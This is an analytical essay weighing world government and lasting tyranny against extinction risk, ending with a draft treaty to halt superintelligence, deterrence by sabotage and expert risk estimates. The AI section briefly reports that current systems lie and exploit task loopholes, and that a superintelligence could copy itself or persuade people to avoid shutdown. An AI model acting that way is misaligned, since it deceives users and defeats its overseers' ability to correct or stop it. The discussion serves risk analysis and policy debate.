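In *Metatechnological mapping and the Ye Wenjie effect*, the astronomer Milan Ćirković makes two proposals, which he calls additions to Bostrom's framework rather than criticisms. The first is to map possible technologies in advance. Researchers might be able to identify which lines of invention lead to black balls, and avoid them, without understanding every technology, much as a good mechanic can tell which parts of a car are likely to fail without knowing every part. Such a map would cost little compared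 with a war, and it could give governments the early warning that Bostrom fears they will lack. But it might also help terrorists find dangerous technologies, and it could not stop a government from developing a weapon that it expected its rivals to build, so states would still need agreements with one another.

Ćirković's second proposal is to fight totalitarianism, because oppression can make people want to destroy civilisation. He names this effect after Ye Wenjie, a character in Liu Cixin's novel *The Three-Body Problem*, who sees Red Guards beat her father to death and later invites aliens to invade the Earth. Global surveillance meant to catch terrorists could create some of them if people resented it enough.

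Bostrom's own reasoning suggests that the direct effect of having more people who want to end civilisation might be small. Nobody knows whether it would take one such person or many thousands to cause devastation with a given black ball, so he estimates that halving their number would reduce the risk from technologies like "easy nukes" by only 5% or 10%. By the same reasoning, doubling their number would raise the risk by a similarly modest amount. But people can resist a global authority without wanting to end civilisation, and widespread resentment could make the transition more violent.

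Ćirković also defends Bostrom against Hobson and Corry, arguing that the drastic measures Bostrom describes are proportionate to the threat and that the world might be unlucky enough to need them. But a superpower that imposed those measures would also be the one judging how great the threat was.

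## Lasting tyranny as a cost that cannot be undone

If that superpower misjudged the threat, or kept its emergency powers after the threat had passed, people who wanted to take those powers back might be unable to. Founders might put off asking whether a world government would become despotic if they could undo their work, but if they can't, they have to count the risk of tyranny among the harms of founding it.

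Lock-in happens when a state of affairs, such as a regime, becomes so stable that later generations cannot change it. It need not be bad. Rousseau's federation, which was supposed to last forever once it had existed for a day, would have locked in peace. But founders cannot arrange for an authority to last only if it turns out well. Control of the main weapons and the absence of rivals would help an authority survive for centuries whether it was good or bad.

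### Kant's soulless despotism

Kant preferred separate states to a universal monarchy, even though separate states are always at risk of war. He thought laws lose force as a government's reach grows, so he expected such a monarchy to become a "soulless despotism" that destroys the seeds of good and then falls into anarchy. He believed every ruler would like to secure peace by dominating the whole world, but that differences of language and religion keep peoples apart.

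Kant predicted that a world government would become despotic and then collapse. People would suffer under the despotism and in the wars after its collapse, but the survivors could found new states. He expected distance to cause the collapse, which was reasonable in 1795, when an order from Madrid took months to reach Manila. Officials can now send an order anywhere in seconds and find out the same day whether anyone obeyed it. Someone who accepts that a world government would become despotic, but doubts that distance would still bring it down, should be more worried than Kant was, because the despotism could last.

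### Why totalitarian regimes have ended

The economist Bryan Caplan thinks a worldwide despotism might last a very long time. In *The totalitarian threat*, Caplan (2008) writes that regimes like those of Stalin, Hitler and Mao killed over 100 million civilians in the twentieth century, though they needed only a small fraction of this brutality to stay in power. He says they used the rest to try to turn ordinary, selfish people into willing servants. Caplan calls a regime totalitarian because of this aim, which most dictators do not share.

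In extracts on the economics website Econlib (2005), Caplan says the best thing about the main totalitarian regimes is that they did not last long. Foreign armies destroyed Hitler's regime after less than thirteen years. The Soviet government killed far fewer of its own people after Stalin died, and the Communist Party lost power in 1991. After Mao's death, Deng Xiaoping let the Chinese return to fairly normal lives. Caplan asks whether such regimes are bound to be short-lived or whether the world was lucky.

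He thinks totalitarian regimes ended partly by luck, because those that escaped military defeat failed at succession. A regime lasts only if each generation of leaders believes in it as firmly as the one before. Its rulers could protect future leaders from doubt by isolating them from the outside world, but the country would then fall behind its rivals in technology and wealth. If they let future leaders learn from abroad, some would see that people in freer countries live better and would lose faith. A totalitarian world state would have no rivals to fall behind, no freer countries for its officials to envy, and no foreign enemies to invade it.

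Technology might also help with succession. Caplan, quoted on Econlib, suggests that a regime could protect itself with genetic testing, since genes partly shape political views. Extending rulers' lives would delay succession, and better surveillance would make plots easier to detect.

The history fits this explanation, but there are only a few cases and at least one counts against it. North Korea's rulers have passed power from father to son twice since 1948, next to a far richer and freer South Korea. They have kept most of their people ignorant and poor, and have relied on Chinese help. A totalitarian regime can evidently survive succession without ruling the world, so a world state may be less essential to lasting tyranny than Caplan supposes. But North Korea's rulers would presumably have found it easier to keep power without a rival next door.

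One reader of Econlib objected that a world despot would lack a foreign enemy, the usual excuse for seizing extraordinary powers. This difference is real but probably small. Stalin justified his purges largely by claiming to have found traitors at home. He linked them to foreign powers, but the rulers of a world state could accuse separatists instead.

### A 5% chance and what it rests on

Caplan estimated a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge in the next thousand years and then last for at least a thousand more. He put the chance at 0.1% if the number of independent countries does not fall, and at 25% if it falls to one.

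These figures imply that Caplan considered a single world state unlikely. If he had given it much more than a one in five chance of forming, the 25% risk under such a state would alone have made the overall risk higher than 5%.

The 25% estimate includes cases where the number of countries falls to one because a totalitarian state has conquered the rest. The difference between 25% and 0.1% therefore does not measure how much uniting the world would raise the risk of lasting tyranny. A union that democracies formed by agreement should carry a lower risk than the average for all unions, though Caplan does not say how much lower.

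Nobody can check his numbers against a record, since no world state has existed. They rest on his reading of a few regimes and on guesses about technology over a thousand years. As Econlib quotes him, he acknowledged the "complexity and guesswork" involved. No evidence would contradict an estimate of 3% or 50% for the risk under a single world state.

*Risks of stable totalitarianism*, published by the career-advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, puts the risk of perpetual totalitarianism much lower than Caplan's 5%, because most long-lasting tyrannies would eventually end. Some of this disagreement is only apparent, because 80,000 Hours describes Caplan's 5% as the risk of perpetual totalitarianism, while he was estimating the risk of a regime that lasts a thousand years or more.

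Caplan also warns that fear of disaster could bring about such a tyranny. According to 80,000 Hours, he thinks fascists and communists both believed that the world faced a grave danger, that only great sacrifices could avert it, and that these sacrifices required total control. Arguments for a world government to prevent extinction can take the same form. Caplan therefore asks supporters of these arguments to consider that "unification itself is the greater threat".

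"Greater" depends on what he compares it with. On Econlib, Caplan wrote that nuclear war was the only one of the book's disasters that gave him pause, and that the others were not clearly more dangerous to any of us than flying. Someone who agrees has little reason to accept even a small risk of tyranny, but someone who accepts Ord's one in six chance of catastrophe this century has much more to gain from an authority that works.

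### Losing the right to leave

Unlike many opponents of world government, Ilya Somin, a law professor at George Mason University, is not a nationalist. He favours free trade and a strong presumption of open borders, and in *A Cosmopolitan Case Against World Government* (2017) he opposes a world state partly because he values migration. In a later version for the Cato Institute, he argues that people have more influence when they move to another country than when they vote. One vote almost never changes an election, so most voters have little reason to learn about policy, whereas people who emigrate get a different government and so have good reason to choose carefully. Under a world government, people could no longer move to a place with a different government.

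Somin concedes that a world government might open its internal borders, so that people could move more freely between regions than they can between countries now. That would help people fleeing a bad regional government, but not those fleeing the central one. Leaving a country is also harder today than his argument suggests. Fewer than one in twenty people live outside the country where they were born, and the worst governments often stop people from leaving, as East Germany did until 1989. But even people who cannot leave may benefit from other countries, because exiles can publish and organise there.

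Somin also points out that a small yearly risk adds up. He writes that if a democratic world government had a 1% chance of becoming a dictatorship each year, the chance over a century would be 37%. That is the chance that it would still be a democracy; the chance of dictatorship would be 63%, which strengthens his point. In the earlier example of ordinary wars, the authority had to last 400 years to make up for the war that founded it. At a 1% yearly risk, it would have less than a 2% chance of staying democratic that long.

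The 1% is only an illustration, though Somin thinks the true figure could be higher, since most of the world's people have lived under democracy only briefly or never. Not every dictatorship would last. Spain and Portugal became democracies again in the 1970s, but they had democratic neighbours whose prosperity they hoped to share. Somin guesses that if a world government formed, the chance of it becoming totalitarian within a century or two would be far below 50%.

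### One government to capture

Bostrom describes a world government as a "single point of failure". When one country adopts a disastrous policy, people can compare it with other countries and see that a different policy works better. The rulers of a world state could forbid the experiments that would show they were wrong, and political progress might end.

Bostrom also worries that governments preparing for a weapon that anyone could make might install a surveillance system in advance and leave it mostly switched off. He calls this "turnkey totalitarianism" because someone could turn the key later, even if the builders never meant to. He quotes a warning about cameras in every home that officials may activate only with a warrant. Officials might respect this rule for years, but the cameras would still be there when a less scrupulous government took office.

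Tabarrok goes further and argues that a global surveillance state could increase the risk of catastrophe. Its rulers would have to stay in power, and he expects at least 15% of the population to resent them strongly. Killing all those people would be a disaster as large as the ones the rulers were supposed to prevent. The rulers would also have reason to hold back new technology in general, because new industries enrich people who then want political power, as merchants did in feudal Europe. Humanity would then be less able to deal with natural dangers. The rulers would also want the most destructive weapons for themselves.

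The first of these steps is the least likely, because most unpopular governments frighten their opponents instead of killing them all, but it could happen. Between 1975 and 1979, about a fifth of Cambodia's people died under the Khmer Rouge. The killing stopped because Vietnam invaded, and under a world state there would be no outside country to do the same. The point about weapons is less convincing, since a single arsenal with no rival to aim at seems safer than nine national ones, unless a civil war splits it. Tabarrok gives good reasons to doubt that a world state would greatly reduce the risk of catastrophe, but he doesn't show that one would increase that risk.

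### Weighing tyranny against extinction

Even if a union would reduce the risk of extinction, the reduction has to outweigh the added risk of tyranny. Let a good future be worth 1 and extinction 0. Lasting tyranny destroys a fraction f of the future's value, so it leaves 1 − f. If unification lowers the chance of extinction by x and raises the chance of lasting tyranny by t, it gains x and loses f × t. Ignoring the harm of the transition, it pays only if

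x > f × t

Suppose unification raises the chance of lasting tyranny by 10 percentage points, and such a tyranny would destroy half of the future's value. Unification must then lower the chance of extinction by more than 5 points to do more good than harm. The table shows the reduction needed under other assumptions.

| Added chance of lasting tyranny | Tyranny destroys 10% of the future's value | 50% | 100% |
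|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.1 points | 0.5 points | 1 point |
| 10 points | 1 point | 5 points | 10 points |
| 25 points | 2.5 points | 12.5 points | 25 points |

Ord's one in six is about 17 percentage points. If unification added 25 points to the chance of a tyranny that destroyed everything of value, even an authority that removed all of Ord's risk would not be worth having. An authority that prevented only nuclear war would remove just the 0.1% risk that Ord gives for a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers. If lasting tyranny destroyed half of everything of value (f = 0.5), that authority would do more harm than good by raising the chance of such a tyranny by more than 0.2 points.

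The value of f depends mostly on how long the tyranny lasts compared with how long humanity could. If people would otherwise flourish for a hundred centuries, a regime that ruined ten of them would destroy 10% of the future. Caplan's thousand-year regime might therefore be terrible but not permanent. Ord, whom 80,000 Hours quotes, similarly counts a tyranny as an existential catastrophe only if it closes off almost all of humanity's potential, for example because people never recover from it. Otherwise he calls it a dark age. 80,000 Hours thinks a perpetual tyranny might be worse than extinction, in which case f would be above 1.

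People who give extinction enormous weight because it would prevent all later generations from existing must also give lasting tyranny great weight, because those generations would have to live under it. Someone who counts only people now alive would worry much less about a tyranny becoming permanent, because a regime that outlived those people would be no worse for them than one that fell when the last of them died.

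The calculation must also include the chance that the attempt at union fails and the chance that it causes extinction itself. A failed attempt brings neither the added safety nor the added risk of tyranny. If q is the chance of success and w is the chance that the attempt ends in extinction, the attempt does more good than harm only if q × (x − f × t) is greater than w. Suppose x is 9 points and f × t is 5, so that a successful union would be clearly worthwhile. With a one in four chance of success, the attempt would gain an average of 1 point before subtracting w. A founding war with more than a 1% chance of ending in extinction would then do more harm than good.

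Tyranny also changes the calculation for ordinary wars. Take the founding war that kills 50 million people and has a one in four chance of success. The authority would prevent 500,000 deaths a year if it governed well, but suppose there is a one in five chance that it would be a tyranny from the start and kill a million people a year instead. A successful founding would then save an average of 200,000 lives a year, and the break-even time would rise from 400 years to 1,000. If the tyranny killed 2 million a year, the average saving would be zero and the authority would never make up for the deaths in its founding war. Caplan's figure of 100 million victims in a century comes to about a million a year, when the world had far fewer people and these regimes ruled only some of them.

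### Limits on the authority

Defenders of a world federation reply that its founders could limit its powers in a constitution. Somin doubts that the limits would hold, because central governments in the United States, Canada and Australia have gained power over time, especially in crises. But all three countries are still democracies after more than a century, so centralisation alone does not lead to tyranny. Germany is a more worrying case, because Hitler obtained emergency powers within weeks of taking office in 1933 and had abolished the parliaments of the German states by early 1934. Democracy returned only after foreign armies had defeated him, and at first only in the west of the country.

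A constitution is harder to overturn if nobody controls all the means of enforcing it. Wendt thinks the members of a world state could keep national armies. If they did, they could refuse to obey a despot. Bostrom suggests a surveillance system that works only with the permission of several independent parties and shows officials only the information they need. These arrangements would lower t, but they could also lower x. Armies strong enough to resist a tyrant could also resist a legitimate order to disarm, and a party whose permission is needed for a search could refuse it to hide a weapon.

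Another option is to give the authority very few powers. Bostrom points out that his argument supports only a power to settle disputes that could devastate civilisation, not a power to make states cooperate on everything else. An agency that owned uranium mines, for example, would have no police to arrest its critics. The danger is greater if the authority has an arsenal that no state can match, because its leaders could then demand new powers that nobody could safely refuse.

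In *Is Global Democracy Possible?* (2011), the political scientist Mathias Koenig-Archibugi defends the possibility of a democratic world state by arguing that countries have become democracies without conditions often considered necessary, such as wealth and a shared culture. India, for example, was poor and had hundreds of languages when it became a democracy, and after Indira Gandhi suspended civil liberties in 1975, voters removed her in less than two years. This is a good answer to the claim that a democratic world state is impossible. It is weaker evidence that one would last, because India has always had other democracies to trade with and learn from, and a world state would have none.

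Founders could also try to make unification reversible, for instance by letting the authority's powers expire unless the members renew them. If people could end a tyranny after twenty years, it would destroy only 0.2% of a future lasting 10,000 years. Even with t at 10 points, unification would then need to lower the chance of extinction by only 0.02 points. Making tyranny reversible would therefore help far more than halving its chance. But an expiry date works only if the authority's leaders cannot ignore it, and a state that expects the authority to end has a reason to prepare weapons for that day.

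### Tyranny in a divided world

A divided world could also end in global tyranny, since one state might conquer the rest. In the passage that 80,000 Hours quotes, Ord notes that Hitler and Stalin both built empires while keeping extreme control over their people, though it is unclear whether either meant to rule the world or could have done so for long. So t is the chance of lasting tyranny with a union minus the chance without one. If those chances were 10% and 4%, t would be 6 points, and with f at 0.5, the union would have to lower the chance of extinction by more than 3 points instead of 5. If a divided world were more likely than a union to end in lasting tyranny, a union would be worthwhile even if it did nothing about extinction, as long as the transition did little harm.

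Another argument for acting early is that some kind of world state is coming anyway. The reader who replied to Caplan on Econlib believed this, and thought a constitution planned in advance would be safer than an empire formed by accident. A second reader asked what data he had for this, and nobody has any. Conquering the world also looks harder now than in 1940, because the conqueror would have to disarm or deter several nuclear powers.

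The case for a planned union is also much stronger if countries join freely. Founders who had won a war would, like a conqueror, start with a victorious army, emergency powers and a defeated population to hold down.

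## An enforced international halt to superintelligence

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty to stop the development of superintelligence. Four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that studies the dangers of advanced AI, published it in November 2025. Among proposals about AI, it comes closest to Rousseau's case, because it would create a common authority over a dangerous activity and allow force against states that refuse to accept it.

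Superintelligence, which nobody has yet built, is an AI system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Scher and colleagues fear that one would kill everyone, either to keep people from making a rival to it or as a side effect of pursuing goals that leave no room for human survival. Engineers shape an AI system's behaviour through automated training rather than writing it line by line. Training adjusts up to trillions of numbers, and nobody can tell from those numbers how the system would act in a new situation. Today's systems sometimes lie to their users and exploit loopholes in their tasks, although their developers try to prevent it. If a system could outwit its makers, people might get no chance to correct such faults. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) adds that nobody could count on switching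 it off, because it could copy itself to other computers or persuade someone to leave it running.

One state could not remove this danger by stopping its own companies. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States stopped alone, a Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If China stopped too, developers elsewhere would probably catch up in a couple of years. A superintelligence built anywhere could kill people everywhere, so a ban would have to cover every country able to build one.

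### What the treaty would require

The treaty would create a federation limited to AI, in which the United States and China govern the other members. These two countries would sign first and form an Executive Council. The Council would act only when both agreed, and either could veto the decisions of the treaty's technical body. The drafters hope that nearly all other states would then join, partly for access to AI chips and partly under pressure. The Council could admit new members but would not have to, and it alone could amend the treaty.

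A state could withdraw after a year's notice, but it would first have to give up or disable its larger groups of AI chips and its equipment for making advanced chips. After it left, the remaining members could still attack it if it worked towards superintelligence.

The limits on training depend on how many arithmetic operations a training run uses. The table also shows how long such a run would take on 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

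| Operations in the training run | Rule | Time on 16 H100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval needed | Up to about a week |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Only approved methods, with written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site | A week to two years |
| More than 10²⁴ | Banned, apart from exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars | More than two years |

Between 50 and 100 models had already passed the upper limit by mid-2025. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3, for example, took about three times as many operations as the limit allows. Scher and colleagues set the limit this low because nobody can reliably predict a system's abilities before training it. People could keep using the older models but could not retrain them with more than 10²³ operations.

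To enforce these limits, governments would have to find the chips. Within 120 days, every group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s would have to be in a declared facility under inspection. Owners would keep their chips and could run existing AI systems on them. Inspectors could prevent training by connecting the chips with slower cables, because training requires chips to exchange much more data than running a finished model does.

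A site with 100,000 chips is easy to find, since it uses as much electricity as a small city. The drafters expect sites with fewer than about 100 chips to be quite difficult to find. They also estimate that smugglers have already taken between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. New chips are easier to track because a single Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes about 90% of the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

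The treaty would also ban research into better training methods and more efficient AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, better methods have reduced the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability by two-thirds each year. If that continued for five years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take about 4 × 10²¹. Anyone with 16 H100s could then train it in three days without asking permission.

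Scher and colleagues think governments could monitor this research because so few people do it. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff, and that only a few hundred people are critical to the most advanced work. Officials would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in some organisations, and member states would offer asylum to whistleblowers. This is still probably the weakest part of the plan because, as Scher and colleagues admit, a few researchers with ordinary computers might develop a new approach to AI unnoticed.

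States that stayed out could not buy AI chips or the equipment to make them. If they tried to build superintelligence anyway, members would normally begin with sanctions and visa bans. As a last resort, any member with credible evidence could sabotage the project by cyberattack, seize the chips or bomb the data centre. The member would not need the Council's permission, though the Council would review the attack afterwards. It could not annex territory or use the attack to overthrow a government.

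The other members would promise not to retaliate, but a state outside the treaty would have made no such promise. The rules also do little to restrain the two founders, the United States and China. Because the Council needs the consent of both, each could block it from condemning its own conduct. If one caught the other cheating, it would have to act alone against a nuclear power.

### Yudkowsky's case for risking war

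Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the institute, had already argued that the world should accept this danger. In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough*, a 2023 article for *Time*, he called for a worldwide shutdown of large training runs, with no exception for governments or armies. If a country outside the agreement assembled a large group of AI chips, he wanted the others to "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". He also wrote that preventing extinction by AI should take priority over preventing a full nuclear exchange, and that nuclear-armed allies should be ready to run some risk of one.

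Vice's *AI Theorist Says Nuclear War Preferable to Developing Advanced AI* objected that Yudkowsky wanted people to fear a hypothetical extinction more than the nuclear war his own measures might cause. Yudkowsky later explained that he had not proposed nuclear strikes on countries that refused to sign. He meant that governments should destroy a data centre that might kill everyone, even if the country building it had nuclear weapons. He cited Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's unfinished Osirak reactor as a precedent.

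Iraq had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, so the precedent does not show what would happen if someone bombed a data centre in China or the United States. The raid also failed to end Iraq's nuclear ambitions. Saddam Hussein later ran a larger secret programme, which inspectors uncovered only after the Gulf War of 1991.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, make the case at length in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, part of the book's online supplement, they accept that some governments might be reckless enough to go ahead, so a treaty would need real monitoring and enforcement. They expect leaders who understood the danger to be willing to stop the race. They cite treaties on nuclear, biological and chemical weapons as partial precedents, but none of those treaties obliges a nuclear power to let other countries bomb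 its laboratories.

A rough calculation shows that the case for an attack depends heavily on their premise. Suppose that bombing a data centre carried a one in ten chance of starting a nuclear war, and that the war would kill 5 billion people, the figure Shulman and Thornley use. The attack would then cause 500 million deaths on average. With 8 billion people alive, it would save lives on balance only if it lowered the chance of extinction by more than 6.25 percentage points. Yudkowsky would expect an attack to meet this condition easily, because he thinks a powerful enough AI system built under present conditions would kill everyone. Someone who thought the project had a 1% chance of causing extinction should oppose the attack, as should someone who accepted the danger but expected the country to rebuild the data centre underground.

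### Other harms on the way to a halt

A ban may start the race it is meant to prevent if companies expect it. Because people could keep using older models, a company could rush to finish its most powerful system before the treaty took effect, and then keep it. Przeworski's capitalists have a similar motive when they send their money abroad before the election. Rushing to build AI could be far more dangerous, because developers would have less time to check a system they might not be able to control.

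The drafters plan for a rapid start, with governments registering groups of more than 10,000 H100s on the first day and groups of more than 1,000 by the tenth. A group of 1,000 would take almost twelve days to reach the upper limit, so there would be little time to finish a large run once the treaty took effect. But governments and companies would have months or years to race during the negotiations. Scher and colleagues also describe a gradual route that begins with joint declarations and exchanges of information. Fearon's work suggests that small steps can ease a commitment problem, but here they would also give everyone more warning. Freezing the largest training runs before the rest of the treaty was ready would reduce the incentive to hurry.

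If someone had already trained a dangerous system, the treaty would also have to control how people used it. In August 2025 Scher and colleagues thought it was not obvious that existing systems could by themselves do much to advance the creation of superintelligence. A year later Rendall and colleagues wrote that AI could arguably be seen starting to speed up its own development, because AI programs had become so important in AI engineering. If Rendall and colleagues are right, a halt now would need more intrusive inspections than the draft provides for.

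Those inspections would already be intrusive. An engineer in Paris who had once worked on training methods might have to answer questions from American and Chinese officials. Inspectors could demand entry to suspected sites in any member country up to twenty times a year, with access within 24 hours. Governments might accept this at a commercial data centre but resist it at a military base. The draft therefore allows lighter inspection of sensitive sites, which would give a government that wanted to cheat good reason to use one.

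Inspection would also help an attacker, as Coe and Vaynman found with other weapons. Scher and colleagues consider it an advantage that chips gathered in declared facilities would be easier to disable if a state broke the treaty. But a state that feared its rival would worry that the rival could use the list of facilities to choose targets.

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) are more hopeful about verification. They argue that a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from civilian AI and separate from the rest of the economy, and that verification has worked in the past under these conditions. This seems too optimistic because the same chips can train a new model and run an old one, which is why the draft would need inspectors to watch how people used them.

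The treaty would also delay whatever good more powerful systems could do. About 60 million people die each year. If those systems would have prevented one death in a hundred, a twenty-year halt would result in 12 million more deaths, or 120 million if they would have prevented one in ten. Rendall and colleagues quote William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse, who think that without an agreement to slow down, AI is likely to produce a century's worth of technological progress in a decade. Sceptics reply that even brilliant ideas take time to be produced and put to use. The treaty would allow AI research aimed at particular uses such as drug discovery and medical diagnosis, so patients would lose only the additional benefit of more general systems, though that might be most of the benefit.

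### Whether a race would be worse for freedom

Scher and colleagues admit that a government could misuse the powers to track chips, training runs and researchers, but they argue that continuing without a halt carries a far greater risk of authoritarianism. A private company would probably build the first superintelligence, with little public oversight. If the system obeyed its makers, perhaps one to ten people would control the most powerful technology ever made. A halt would give everyone else time to set up institutions that could restrain those few people.

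Katzke and Futerman support part of this reply. They argue that any system strong enough to defeat foreign armies would also give its controllers unprecedented power at home. An American project to protect liberal democracy from a foreign superintelligence could therefore end liberal democracy in the United States. A race makes this more likely because the project has to be fast and secret, which leaves the public no say in it.

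The reply is stronger the more likely a controllable superintelligence is. Suppose that without a halt there were a 40% chance of one within twenty years, and a one in four chance that its owners would use it to take power permanently. The risk of lasting tyranny would then be 10%. A halt that prevented this would reduce the total risk as long as the institutions enforcing it added less than 10 percentage points. If the chance of a controllable superintelligence were only 4%, that limit would fall to 1 percentage point.

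Even if the halt worked, it might only postpone some of the 10%. The drafters expect people to build superintelligence eventually, perhaps in a single project under worldwide monitoring, and whoever ran that project would have the same opportunity to seize power. The halt would reduce the risk permanently only if governments used the time to build better safeguards. The treaty would give the government of China, a one-party state, a permanent veto over the rules for doing so.

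The treaty would do little to stop governments from using existing AI to oppress people. They could still use today's systems to watch their citizens, and they would gain new powers over researchers. Scher and colleagues suggest narrow legal powers, transparency and international control as safeguards. They also cite the US government's extensive surveillance, including of Americans, as a precedent for some of what they propose. This shows that such monitoring is possible, but it offers little reassurance about how governments would use it.

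On balance, the reply is convincing to someone who expects superintelligence soon and thinks its makers could control it. It is much weaker for someone who thinks superintelligence is decades away, because they would be accepting new controls now to prevent a distant concentration of power. Governments could also try to restrain AI companies through national laws without banning the technology.

### An unrestrained race

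Whether the halt does more good than harm depends on what would happen without it. Katzke and Futerman argue that a race between the United States and China to build superintelligence would be self-defeating. They accept, for the sake of argument, two assumptions made by people who want the United States to race, which are that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

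If superintelligence could disable a country's nuclear deterrent, rivals of the country closest to building it would have reason to attack before that country finished. They might use cyberattacks or conventional weapons and hope to keep the war limited. The leading country could avoid this danger only if its rivals did not understand the stakes, did not know about the project, or thought they could win the race themselves. If they were close enough to think so, the leading country could not be sure of winning. Even if it did win, it would have to control a system that, by assumption, was strong enough to defeat a superpower.

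Katzke and Futerman therefore call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers that both hold back but will race if it expects the other to. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 3 to each state, racing alone 2, racing together 1, and holding back alone 0. A state should then hold back if it thinks its rival is more than 50% likely to do the same. Inspections can help convince it that the rival will.

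But a government that was confident it could control superintelligence and valued racing alone at 4 would do better to race whatever its rival did. This would be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side races even though both would be better off holding back. An agreement would then need penalties for cheating as well as inspections. The argument for cooperation therefore depends on what leaders believe about the danger, which may not match the real danger.

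Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that the United States should race to build superintelligence because a large lead would let it slow down near the end and work on safety. Rendall and colleagues reply that he assumes both that China would not start a preventive war and that an American government in the lead would choose to slow down. They think the current Trump administration has shown little concern about whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.

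Rendall and colleagues identify three dangers in a race: the United States might lose, the race might lead to war, and both sides might lose control of what they built. A crisis over Taiwan, where much of the world's supply of advanced chips is made, could more easily become a war if each side thought the other was about to gain a decisive lead. But they see reasons to doubt that anyone would start a war to stop superintelligence. Leaders may regard it as science fiction, and both sides have nuclear weapons.

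They also doubt that China and the United States are in an all-out race now. China does not appear to be trying to reach superintelligence first, at least in public, and the United States has repeatedly loosened its controls on selling advanced chips to China. They quote the researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who thinks people connected to the United States have created almost all of the race narrative. If he is right, comparing a halt with an unrestrained race makes the halt look better than it should. Talk of a race could still start one, and companies competing for customers can neglect safety without government pressure.

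Rendall and colleagues are less confident than Scher and colleagues that a halt could last, because they expect better algorithms to eventually let people build superintelligence on widely available computers. The treaty's ban on research is meant to prevent this, but if it only slowed such research, the halt might cause most of the transition harm and postpone the danger by just a few years. Rendall and colleagues think joint safety research could succeed even if more ambitious agreements failed, and such research needs neither a new authority nor a threat of war.

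### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt and AI entrepreneur Alexandr Wang propose another way to prevent a race. They argue that a state that tried to dominate the world through AI should expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The rivals might begin with cyberattacks and, if those failed, bomb data centres. If every government expected this, none would gain much by racing. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction.

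This kind of deterrence needs no treaty or common authority, so it would avoid much of the monitoring and let ordinary AI development continue. But governments would have to notice a dangerous project in time, be able to cripple it, and be willing to risk retaliation. Rendall and colleagues give reasons to doubt all three. AI is harder to count than missiles, and tests of its abilities are often wrong. Analysts disagree about whether cyberattacks would do enough damage. It is also hard to imagine the United States or China attacking a nuclear power over work that looks harmless. Two of the critics they cite, Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, think mutual sabotage probably won't work.

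Sabotage may also have to continue indefinitely, since a damaged project can start again. Suppose each attack delayed a rival by a year and had a 1% chance of leading to nuclear war. Over twenty years, the chance of war would be about 18%. The risk would be much lower if the threat of sabotage deterred rivals without being carried out. A treaty could help by defining in advance which activities would provoke an attack and by letting inspectors settle false alarms.

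The draft treaty also relies on threats to sabotage AI projects, so the halt partly resembles this kind of deterrence. If states would attack each other's data centres without a treaty, the baseline already includes the risk of war over such attacks, and only the risk added by the treaty would count as transition harm. The treaty could make war less likely if its rules and inspections prevented some attacks.

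### How likely a catastrophe is

Experts disagree widely about how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, 38% thought there was at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, if AI came to outperform humans at every task. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has put the chance of something going catastrophically wrong for human civilisation at 10 to 25%. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites a forecasting tournament in which participants put the chance that AI causes human extinction this century at about 3%.

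In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues asked 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk from AI over the next five years. The experts answered anonymously in three rounds, and could read one another's reasons and change their answers. They gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if organisations and governments took no new measures against AI risks. Their average estimate for dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design, was 21.5%. Assuming practical safety measures, they put only five risks above 10%, including dangerous capabilities.

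These figures include catastrophes far smaller than extinction. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or caused more than $100 billion in losses. A single hurricane can cause losses that large. The study is better evidence that many experts expect serious harm than that they would support a halt enforced by war. It also suggests that less drastic measures could reduce much of the risk, though some of the worst risk would remain.

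Estimates of the chance of extinction differ so much partly because several things would have to go wrong. A Lawfare review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book lists three questions the book leaves unsettled: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI system with the wrong goals could overthrow humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman system. Suppose extinction requires that developers fail to give the system the right goals, that the system defeats humanity, and that no earlier accident frightens people into stopping. Someone who thinks each of these is 90% likely, given the ones before it, should put the chance of extinction at 73%, while someone who thinks each is 30% likely should put it at just under 3%.

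The table uses 3% as a low estimate and 25% as a high estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction without a halt. The high estimate is the top of Amodei's range, though he was speaking of catastrophe more broadly. The table also assumes that a halt would halve this risk and that a nuclear war would kill 5 billion people. Each entry is the expected number of lives saved by the halt, minus the expected number lost to an added risk of nuclear war.

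| Added chance of nuclear war | 3% chance of extinction | 10% | 25% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 70 million saved | 350 million saved | 950 million saved |
| 5 points | 130 million lost | 150 million saved | 750 million saved |
| 20 points | 880 million lost | 600 million lost | No difference |

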